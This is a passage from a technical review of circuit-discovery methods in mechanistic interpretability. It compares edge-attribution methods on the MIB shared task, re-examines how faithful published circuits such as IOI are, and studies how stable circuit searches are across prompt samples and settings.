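In their shared-task entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning. They started Edge Pruning from the EAP-IG-inputs scores instead of from scratch. Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG and changed how they selected edges. They resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most helpful edges, filled the rest by absolute score, and used an optimisation program to choose the final set. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single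 edges.

The table compares these entries with EAP-IG-inputs on the two IOI models that all three teams tested. Each cell gives CPR first, then CMD.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 |
| Mondorf and colleagues, combined scores | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 |
| Nikankin and colleagues, edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 |
| Brunello and colleagues, path scores | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 |

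Combining scores gave the highest CPR, while better edge selection gave the lowest CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric, whereas Mondorf and colleagues report that their method had the best overall CPR and CMD on the leaderboard. Both can be true, because Mondorf and colleagues had a CMD of 0.04 on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, against 0.08 for Nikankin and colleagues, and this advantage outweighs their small deficits on IOI. However, Mondorf and colleagues submitted results for only these three combinations of model and task, and Nikankin and colleagues had a poor CMD of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1.

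The improvements in CMD are also too small to mean much. The baseline scores in the shared-task report are identical to those Mueller and colleagues published for MIB's public test set, but the teams' scores come from a private one. For EAP-IG-activations on IOI in GPT-2 small, switching between the two sets changes CMD by 0.01, which is as large as the gap between some entries. The gains in CPR are larger and harder to dismiss.

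### Does CMD penalise finding harmful edges?

Edin and colleagues object to CMD because it can give a worse score to a method that correctly identifies harmful components. Selecting edges by absolute score adds strongly harmful ones to the circuit before the many weaker edges that offset them. Faithfulness then falls below 1 and CMD rises.

Suppose one edge adds 1 to the metric, one subtracts 0.4 and four add 0.1 each, so that the full model scores 1. A method that ranks the edges perfectly by absolute effect adds the harmful edge second. As the circuit grows from one edge to six, faithfulness is 1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and the average distance from 1 is 0.17. A method that underestimates the harmful edge and adds it fourth gets 1, 1.1, 1.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with an average distance of 0.10. A method that misses the harmful edge and adds it last has an average distance of 0.17, the same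 as the perfect ranking.

The objection is sound, but CPR has the opposite weakness. GIM, the method by Edin and colleagues, has an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs. On IOI in Gemma-2 it reaches 3.54, which means that its circuits have on average about three and a half times the model's own effect on the task. GIM is good at separating helpful edges from harmful ones, but these circuits don't reproduce what the model does. On CMD, GIM is about as good as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage may come from distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, because selection by absolute score ignores that distinction.

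*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which replaces the integrated-gradients step in MIB's methods, on five tasks in Llama-3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. The comparison includes only the best-performing RelP variant, which gives RelP some advantage over methods with a single entry. The paper reports only CMD, not CPR, so it is unclear whether RelP separates helpful edges from harmful ones as well as GIM does.

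## Testing faithfulness: the IOI circuit measured again

MIB compares search methods by running the same faithfulness test on all their circuits. Miller and colleagues instead kept published circuits fixed and varied the test. Their main case was the IOI circuit, which had scored 87% in the original study.

### The original test

Wang and colleagues defined each node as an attention head at a particular token position. An S-inhibition head, for example, belongs to the circuit only at the last token of the prompt. To test the circuit, they replaced every head-and-position pair outside it with its mean over the three-name prompts. They computed each mean within a template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. The circuit contains only 1.1% of the pairs, but its average logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56.

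A high faithfulness score turned out to be weak evidence that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it scored better than their full circuit even though it left out heads they knew mattered.

They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same nodes from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. The larger circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, while the smaller one did not. But when they searched for the sets that maximized the gap between circuit and model, both circuits did badly. For the larger circuit the gap reached 3.09, which is most of the model's logit difference.

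### One change at a time

Miller and colleagues varied the faithfulness test in six ways:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | much higher, close to 150% on average |
| Use activations from individual three-name prompts instead of means | lower, but statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ignore token positions | lower |
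| Compute the means from more prompts | higher |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first | higher than for prompts that name the indirect object first |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | much higher |

The switch from nodes to edges matters because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections. A node test keeps every connection between the circuit's heads, including ones they did not describe, such as those from the previous token heads directly to the name movers. It therefore tests a larger circuit than the one they proposed.

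Ablating edges at the specified token positions comes closest to testing the hypothesis behind the IOI circuit. It gives a median score well over 100%, so the isolated circuit usually favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. An average near 150% is further from the 100% target than 87% is. Some of the connections that the edge test removes probably reduce the logit difference in the full model.

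When the test doesn't distinguish between token positions, the circuit's heads work normally throughout the prompt. This leaves more of the model intact, yet the score falls. So a stricter test doesn't necessarily give a lower score.

Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% by averaging only about four prompts for each mean, and larger sets gave higher scores. They suspect an oversight in the code. The public version divides the requested number of prompts among the templates, which leaves only a few for each mean. An average over so few prompts still depends on the particular names in them, and they think this pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. This would also explain the lower scores under resampling, which uses one prompt at a time.

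They advise matching the test to the circuit's description, ablating edges if the circuit is defined as a set of edges and ablating at specific positions if the description includes them. By that rule, the IOI circuit scores well over 100%, not 87%. They don't think there is always a correct choice between mean ablation and resampling.

### Two ways to average

The last row of the table concerns arithmetic. If $m_i$ is the model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ is the circuit's, there are two natural ways to get an average percentage from $n$ prompts:

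$$\text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} \qquad\qquad \text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. An invented example with two prompts shows how far apart the results can be:

| | Model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

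The circuit is off by 1 on both prompts, too low on the first and too high on the second. The ratio of means is 2.25 / 2.25 = 100%, so the circuit looks perfect, because the two errors cancel. The mean of ratios is 187.5%, so the circuit looks nearly twice as strong as the model, because the model's logit difference on the second prompt is small, which exaggerates the error there. Reporting the average absolute error, here 1, would avoid both problems.

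### Variation between prompts

Averages also hide variation between prompts. When Miller and colleagues replaced node activations with their means, the interquartile range of the scores (the spread of the middle half of the prompts) was as wide as 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They think a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good average, because otherwise its design may partly reflect errors that happen to cancel out.

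In 2026, Wu and colleagues replied that the extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero. Suppose the model's logit difference on a third prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01. The circuit is again off by 1, but its score is 10,100%.

To test this explanation, they measured unfaithfulness:

$$U = \left| 1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}} \right| = \frac{|Q_{\text{model}} - Q_{\text{circuit}}|}{|Q_{\text{model}}|}$$

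Here $Q$ is how much the model's or circuit's metric changes between the corrupted and clean versions of a prompt. A value of 0 is best.

Wu and colleagues first checked whether unfaithfulness varies because one circuit has to serve many prompts. That doesn't seem to be the reason, since unfaithfulness still varied greatly when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. In one set of prompts, GPT-2 small had to choose a plural verb after a phrase of the form "The books from the tables". Most of the circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, while some larger circuits reached about 80. Because of such jumps, they scored each circuit by the worst value at its own size or any larger size they tried.

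This score was negatively correlated with the size of the model's effect, so the worst scores tended to occur on prompts where the effect was small. The absolute gap between circuit and model, without the division, was positively correlated with effect size. The circuit's output on the worst-scoring prompts was therefore typically at least as close to the model's as on other prompts, and often closer.

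Wu and colleagues found that when the effect is small, the most important edges contribute much less, while the minor ones contribute only slightly less. This is why the gap doesn't shrink in proportion to the effect. Suppose that on one prompt, the edges in a circuit contribute 9 and the edges outside it contribute 1, so the circuit misses 10% of the effect. On a prompt with a smaller effect, the contributions might be 1 and 0.8. The circuit then misses 44% of the effect, even though the gap has fallen from 1 to 0.8.

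These correlations mostly held on subject-verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On Greater-Than, the absolute gap first rose with the model's effect and then fell, so Wu and colleagues measured that correlation only over the lower 70% of each template's range of effects.

They recommend the ratio of means, partly because it gives little weight to prompts where the model barely shows the behaviour. It also matches the usual search methods, which average each edge's score over all prompts.

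### What the reply leaves standing

The reply is convincing about the outliers and gives a good reason not to use the mean of ratios. It is weaker as a defense of the IOI circuit, because Wu and colleagues tested circuits from their own automated search, not the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues chose by hand.

Extreme outliers also barely affect a median or an interquartile range. GPT-2 small almost always favours the right name on IOI prompts, and by a wide margin on average, so margins near zero are probably rare. The median well over 100% under edge ablation and the wide spread among ordinary prompts therefore need another explanation. Switching to the ratio of means doesn't remove the sensitivity to method, because that ratio also depends on the number of reference prompts and the order of the names.

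*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also found large differences, using a test that involves no division. It paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, resampled everything outside the circuit, and measured the KL divergence from the full model's output.

| Circuit | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
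| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

A KL divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit typically gives the model's most likely tokens about 170 times less probability than the model does. Many of the worst IOI pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. On Greater-Than, the circuit and the model had the same most likely token even in the ten worst cases.

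This is a harsh test of the IOI circuit, which is only supposed to choose between two names. KL divergence counts every token, and the corrupted prompts could also have a different place and object. I think the IOI result is good evidence that the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's full output, but weaker evidence that it chooses the wrong name.

Variengien, who worked on the original IOI study, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing. The logit difference fell to 22% (±64 percentage points) of its original value. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is still one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and are hard to describe briefly. This seems about right, given how much the other tests disagree.

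### Docstring completion and athletes

In its original test, the docstring circuit looked even better than the IOI circuit. The researchers resampled the heads outside the circuit, ignored token positions, and counted how often the right argument name had the highest logit. Miller and colleagues report 58% for the circuit and 56% for the full model. These figures don't show whether the circuit and the model succeeded on the same prompts.

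The circuit did much worse when Miller and colleagues resampled edges instead of nodes, but it did much better on the edge test when they used means instead of resampling. Specifying token positions dramatically lowered the score for both nodes and edges, which suggests that the circuit's heads also matter at positions its description omits. On IOI, specifying positions had raised the score, so no standard correction would convert one study's score into another's.

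The probability of the correct argument name also varied widely between docstring prompts. This probability isn't divided by the model's effect, so a small denominator can't explain the variation.

Nanda and colleagues studied the circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays, and mean-ablated the edges outside it. When Miller and colleagues resampled those edges instead, accuracy fell to zero, as it did when they resampled the whole model. This doesn't refute the original claim, because Nanda and colleagues wanted to find where the model looks up the sport, not every component it needs to answer. Ablating the circuit itself tests that claim better, and it destroyed performance with both means and resampling.

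### Testing circuits against chance

A percentage by itself doesn't show how good a circuit should be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed statistical tests with explicit standards. Their three strictest tests are:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outperform the full model on about half the prompts. They allowed a range of 40% to 60%.
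- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing most edges that the researchers had added at random.

They applied the tests to two compiled models with known circuits and to four circuits from trained models. One of the four, the induction circuit, continues repeated sequences in a two-layer model.

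| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled models | none, outputs identical | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its main results list the circuit as minimal, but according to its appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits passed, and fewer than half of the docstring edges differed significantly from random ones.

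The IOI circuit's score of 24% is hard to reconcile with the edge test by Miller and colleagues, where the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit outperformed the model on most prompts. The settings probably account for much of the difference. Shi and colleagues used the configuration from Conmy and colleagues, which resamples edges and ignores token positions, and both choices tend to lower the score.

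The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the model does better, not by how much. In the earlier two-prompt example, the circuit does better on one prompt and worse on the other, so it meets the standard despite being off by 1 each time, while a circuit that always fell short by 0.001 would fail.

A pass can also be misleading. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no significant difference or dependence, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real problem.

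The minimality results are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. As they removed more edges from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. They connect this pattern to heads such as the negative name movers.

They also found that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A large random circuit can easily lack something essential, so this comparison is less demanding than it sounds. If a task needs 20 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 0.9, the chance that it keeps all 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The result shows that the published circuits are far from random, but not that they are complete.

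Removing a circuit gave less consistent results. For all four circuits from trained models, it did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. But on IOI and Greater-Than, resampling the whole model did less damage than resampling the circuit alone. This may be because resampling everything produces the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, while resampling only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

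## Whether the same search returns the same circuit

Miller and colleagues evaluated the same IOI circuit with different faithfulness tests and got different scores. Repeating a circuit search can also change the circuit itself, because the result depends on the sample of prompts as well as the settings.

### A circuit as an estimate

An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. A search measures the effect on a sample of prompts, averages the results, and keeps the edge if the average passes a cut-off. A different sample gives slightly different averages, so an edge near the cut-off may appear in one circuit but not in another.

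Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and the two candidates have true average effects of 1.05 and 1.00. The table shows how often a search would pick the weaker edge, assuming the sampling errors are independent and roughly normal.

| Standard deviation of each effect across prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Half its mean | 25% | 1.5% |
| 1.2 times its mean | 39% | 18% |

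Both rows are realistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) ablated edges in GPT-2 small one at a time and found that an edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its mean. Estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the fast gradient-based approximation, varied by more than their mean. So some of the instability comes from the model, which uses an edge more on some prompts than on others, and the approximation adds to it.

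To compare two circuits, researchers usually compute the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 15, they contain 25 distinct edges, so the index is 15/25 = 0.6. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits.

### Drawing the prompts again

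Méloux and colleagues repeated the search many times with EAP-IG, which averages gradients over inputs between the corrupted and clean ones. They tested IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them instruction-tuned. They made 100 datasets by bootstrapping, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset and allows repeats. Drawing 100 times from 100 prompts this way leaves out about 37 of them. In a separate test, they generated new datasets instead.

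In the table, overlap is the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. Error is the share of prompts on which a circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

| Model | Task | Bootstrap: overlap | Bootstrap: error | New datasets: overlap | New datasets: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 6% |
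| Llama | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Llama | IOI | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| Llama | Subject-verb | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |
| Llama Instruct | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 21% | 0.51 | 18% |
| Llama Instruct | IOI | 0.34 | 69% | 0.76 | 22% |
| Llama Instruct | Subject-verb | 0.69 | 75% | 0.77 | 74% |

The average overlap is 0.561 under bootstrapping and 0.790 with new datasets. This gap is odd, because bootstrapping is supposed to imitate drawing new prompts. It probably arose because the bootstrap samples came from an existing dataset, while the new datasets came from a generator. On IOI, the Llama circuits found with generated prompts were also far more accurate, so the low bootstrap scores there may be due more to a failed search than to sampling.

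The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement is not very informative either, because the search with the usual settings returned a circuit with a single edge. The search requires a path from input to output, so that edge must connect them directly, with no attention head or MLP layer in between. Without this case, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuits may be less stable in larger models, since they were more stable in GPT-2 small than in Llama. But model size can't be the whole explanation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* repeated its search on three samples of prompts in GPT-2 and in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In every model, the circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 and reached the same faithfulness at the same size. Three samples are few, but these circuits were much more stable than the Llama circuits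 above.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the dataset fixed and varied how the search scores edges, changing the gradient method, the way it combines an edge's separate scores, and the replacement value. The table gives their results for Llama Instruct. Each cell shows the number of edges in the circuit, then its overlap with the median circuit for that task. The "endpoints only" method uses gradients from only the clean and corrupted inputs.

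| Gradient method | Combined by | Replacement | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject-verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | sum | corrupted prompt | 23 / 0.417 | 3 / 0.286 | 18 / 0.536 |
| EAP-IG-activations | sum | corrupted prompt | 17 / 0.098 | 12 / 0.125 | 24 / 0.531 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | median | corrupted prompt | 10 / 0.086 | 6 / 1.000 | 21 / 0.840 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | sum | mean | 28 / 1.000 | 7 / 0.182 | 24 / 0.960 |
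| EAP-IG-inputs | sum | mean at each position | 33 / 0.298 | 6 / 1.000 | 22 / 0.808 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | sum | corrupted prompt | 16 / 0.571 | 7 / 0.182 | 25 / 1.000 |
| Endpoints only | sum | corrupted prompt | 16 / 0.419 | 9 / 0.071 | 16 / 0.577 |

The lowest overlaps with the reference circuit are 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI. The Greater-Than circuit, found by taking the median instead of the sum and patching from the corrupted prompt instead of the mean, shares 3 edges with the reference. The endpoints-only circuit on IOI shares one.

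However, these IOI circuits are very small, and they disagree with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. The errors hardly depend on the circuit. All five settings that patch from the corrupted prompt have an error of 69% on IOI, whether the circuit has 3 edges or 12, and all five have an error of 20% on Greater-Than. This suggests that the replacement activations largely determine the output and the circuits contribute little. If so, the low overlaps are mostly between circuits that don't perform the task, so they are weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

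Differences in circuit size also lower the index. The 10-edge Greater-Than circuit could score at most 10/28 = 0.36 against the 28-edge reference, even if the reference contained all 10 edges. The clearest case is the base Llama model on IOI, where the endpoints-only method returned 448 edges and the reference circuit had 7. Their overlap was 0.016, the lowest that Méloux and colleagues report for that model, but this equals 7/448, so the larger circuit contains all seven edges of the smaller one.

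In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied settings and prompt samples together on IOI in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations fixed in advance, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 0.04. Mahale then summarized each circuit by its size class and whether early, middle or late layers dominate. These summaries differed for 73.2% of pairs. The figure fell only to 73.1% for pairs with the same prompt sample but to 59.4% for pairs with the same metric, so the settings mattered more than the sample in this experiment.

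Size accounts for much of the low overlap here too. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges, and slightly more had 5,000 or 10,000. Pairs with one circuit from each group make up 23% of all pairs, and their overlap can't exceed 0.002. But even among circuits of equal size, the dominant layers differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the searches found something real, but a researcher who reported only one of these circuits could easily have attributed the behaviour to the wrong part of the model.

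### Noise as a stress test

In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues replaced the usual intervention with noise, added to the embeddings of the relevant tokens in a fixed direction at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. More noise generally made the circuits less accurate and less alike. Relative to their averages, both error and overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2, where the circuits were still fairly accurate. Above 0.5 the circuits became more stable again but performed poorly.

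Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend an amplitude of 0.2 as a starting point for stress-testing circuits in GPT-2 small, since it exposes unstable edges without ruining the circuit. Other models would probably need a different amplitude because their embeddings differ in scale. Above 0.5, the search reliably returned bad circuits, which shows that a repeatable result can still be a bad one.

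### Scoring edges by conductance

If the approximation adds to the instability, a more accurate one might reduce it. This is the idea behind CEAP, the method that Wu and colleagues proposed in June 2026. Instead of weighting every step equally, as EAP-IG does, CEAP uses conductance, which multiplies each step's gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(a_u^{k+1} - a_u^k\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m(x^k)}{\partial h_v}$$

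Here $a_u^k$ is the output of node $u$ after $k$ of the $K$ steps, and the gradients are the same as in EAP-IG.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which the two methods rank a pair of edges differently. The output is the sum of two branches, A and B, and the input moves in three steps.

| Step | Change in A | Gradient for A | Change in B | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
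| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Branch A moves most during step 2, when the output doesn't respond to it. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, and B's is 1. Integrated gradients multiplies A's total change of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3, which gives 1.11. B gets 1, so A wrongly ranks first. The paper prints these scores three times as large, in the same order. Conductance gives the true effects, 0.67 and 1.

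Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance gives a larger absolute score to the branch whose patching changes the output more. They call this property additive order preservation, and integrated gradients lacks it. A transformer's residual stream is such a sum, but later layers combine its parts in more complicated ways, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the right order for every edge in a real model. The theorem also concerns only accuracy. If an edge's true effect varies widely between prompts, its score will vary between samples however accurately a method measures it.

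The evidence that CEAP is more stable is experimental. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts, searched separately within each template, and compared the six pairs of circuits at each size. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG's or more. The paper plots results for individual templates but gives no overall figure, so the typical improvement is hard to state.

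CEAP had no consistent advantage in faithfulness. According to Wu and colleagues, both methods compute their scores along a path that moves the whole model from the corrupted input to the clean one. Patching the edges outside the circuit takes the activations off that path, and the resulting errors can obscure the difference between the methods.

### Leaving out borderline edges

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with borderline components by declining to decide on them. Their method works with any search, and in their main experiments on image classifiers it has three steps:

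1. Delete each image from the dataset with a probability of 60%, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
3. Include a component if it appears in more than 95% of the resulting circuits, exclude it if it is absent from more than 95%, and otherwise abstain. The final circuit leaves out the undecided components.

The actual rule is slightly stricter, because it allows for error in estimating these percentages from 1,000 runs.

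The procedure comes with a guarantee. Suppose someone replaces one image in the dataset. The change matters only in the runs that keep that image, which is 40% of them. A component that appeared in 95% of the circuits must therefore still appear in at least 55%, so the majority can't switch from including it to excluding it. In general, if $p$ is the probability of deletion and $\tau$ is the required share of circuits, the majority is safe against

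$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

added, removed or replaced examples. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 1.

The proof by Anani and colleagues shows that certified decisions won't reverse, which is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit won't change. A component that falls from 95% to 55% keeps its majority but no longer meets the 95% rule, so a new run would abstain on it and it would drop out of the circuit.

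The evidence on repeated searches comes from image models. Anani and colleagues ran the procedure 40 times on each of 100 classes and found an average overlap between circuits of 0.973. Only the random deletions changed between runs, so this result suggests that 1,000 deletions are enough for a consistent circuit, but it doesn't show whether new images would give the same one. In a harder test, they repeated the search on unusual images, such as objects in unfamiliar settings. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did, although results varied widely on one of the four datasets.

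Anani and colleagues also applied the method to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts each for IOI, a harder version of IOI, and Greater-Than. On ordinary prompts, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges than the uncertified ones and matched their 100% accuracy. The certified IOI circuit was still large, with about 4,200 edges (12.9% of the model's total).

The reported results for these tasks don't include how much the circuits from repeated searches overlap. The guarantees cover between 8 and 59 changed prompts, but they require deleting 95% or 99% of the prompts in each run. Deleting 95% leaves an average of five prompts. Deleting 99% leaves an average of one, and more than a third of the random subsets would be empty. Such strong guarantees would be more meaningful with a larger dataset.

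### Is 0.8 a sensible minimum?

Méloux and colleagues propose that a circuit should have a mean overlap of at least 0.8 across 100 or more resampled datasets, though they call this figure tentative. Two circuits of equal size must share about 89% of their edges to reach 0.8, so two 20-edge circuits need 18 edges in common.

Of the eight bootstrap results above, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets this standard, and it does so with a single edge. Half of the results from newly generated datasets meet it, including one for Llama on subject-verb agreement in which the circuits disagree with the model on 77% of prompts. A minimum overlap is therefore useful only alongside a minimum standard of performance. It also does not measure sensitivity to settings, since every resampled search uses the same settings.

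Reusing stored scores can make repeated searches much faster. Anani and colleagues stored the scores for each image and recombined them for every random subset, which cut the time for 1,000 searches from about 17 minutes to 2.4 seconds. This should also work for EAP and its variants, because they score each prompt separately and then combine the scores. It wouldn't work for ACDC, where each decision depends on the edges already removed. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, makes its measure of consistency across searches optional because the measure requires rerunning the search.

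A low overlap also doesn't show how much the differences matter, because the index counts every edge equally. In the example with two 20-edge circuits, the five edges that differ could carry 1% of the effect or most of it, and the index would be 0.6 either way. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits in Gemma-2-2B to construct steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The sycophancy circuits found from two different samples of examples had an overlap of only 0.58, but their steering vectors pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.97) and reduced sycophancy by about the same amount. This test is forgiving because each vector averages over many parts of the circuit, but it does show that a method can give similar results even when many of the edges change.

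Méloux and colleagues counted how often each edge appeared in 330 circuits from GPT-2 small, found with many combinations of settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and about half of those appeared in at least 10% of the circuits. The connection from MLP layer 10 to the logits appeared in 91.5%. The circuits therefore differed mostly in which edges they included from a small part of the model, though a handful of edges appeared consistently.

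*CIRCUS* (2026) labels edges as core, contingent or noise according to how often they survive across pruning settings. The labels depend on which settings the researcher includes, and the tests so far cover only short factual prompts in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

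## Whether a task has a single circuit

Most of the searches described so far average each edge's score over many prompts and return one circuit for the whole task. This makes sense only if the model uses roughly the same edges on all the prompts. The table shows an invented example in which the model uses different edges for two wordings of the same task.

| Edge | Effect with wording 1 | Effect with wording 2 | Average |
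|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the search keeps only one edge, it picks C, although C isn't the most important edge for either wording. If it keeps all three, it returns a circuit that the model never uses in full. Averaging can also hide an edge that helps with one wording and hurts with the other, because the two effects cancel.

### Scoring prompts one at a time

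Wu and colleagues tested the assumption that a task has a single circuit by using CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from the same task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The same groups appeared when the team compared the rankings of all edges, so the split doesn't come from the cut-off used to select edges for each circuit.

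They also found that circuits depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is harder to interpret because average unfaithfulness stayed above their target of 0.2 even with 6,000 edges per circuit, nearly a fifth of the model's edges.

Part of the split on subject-verb agreement may come from how the prompts differ. In "The books from the tables", the corrupted prompt changes "books", so attention heads have to carry the noun's number forward to the last token. In "The teachers that the parent", the corrupted prompt changes "parent", which is already at the last token. Six of the 15 templates change the last noun. If the two groups follow this divide, the model does compute the answer differently between them, but that wouldn't show that any rewording changes the circuit.

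Wu and colleagues also swapped the circuits of two prompts from different templates. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of only 0.13. The scores are the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

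They conclude that the borrowed circuit pushed the second prompt's answer in the wrong direction. But everything outside the circuit keeps its activation from the corrupted prompt, which normally favours the wrong verb form, so a score of −0.22 could mean that the circuit did nothing. Transfer in the other direction worked fairly well despite the low overlap.

Wu and colleagues argue that researchers may be unable to find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can have countless wordings. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Under that definition every task has one circuit, but researchers would still need a rule for deciding when two circuits are the same.

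### Does sparse training merge the circuits?

Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models have unusually small circuits. One possible reason is that sparsity forces a model to handle different wordings with the same edges. Wu and colleagues tested this on two Python tasks: closing a string with the right quotation mark and predicting what follows "else" or "elif". They kept about 5.2% of the edges for each prompt and averaged the overlap between the edges kept for prompts from different templates.

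| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse model with similar test loss (3.7 million non-zero weights) | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse model with 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse model with 0.9 million non-zero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |

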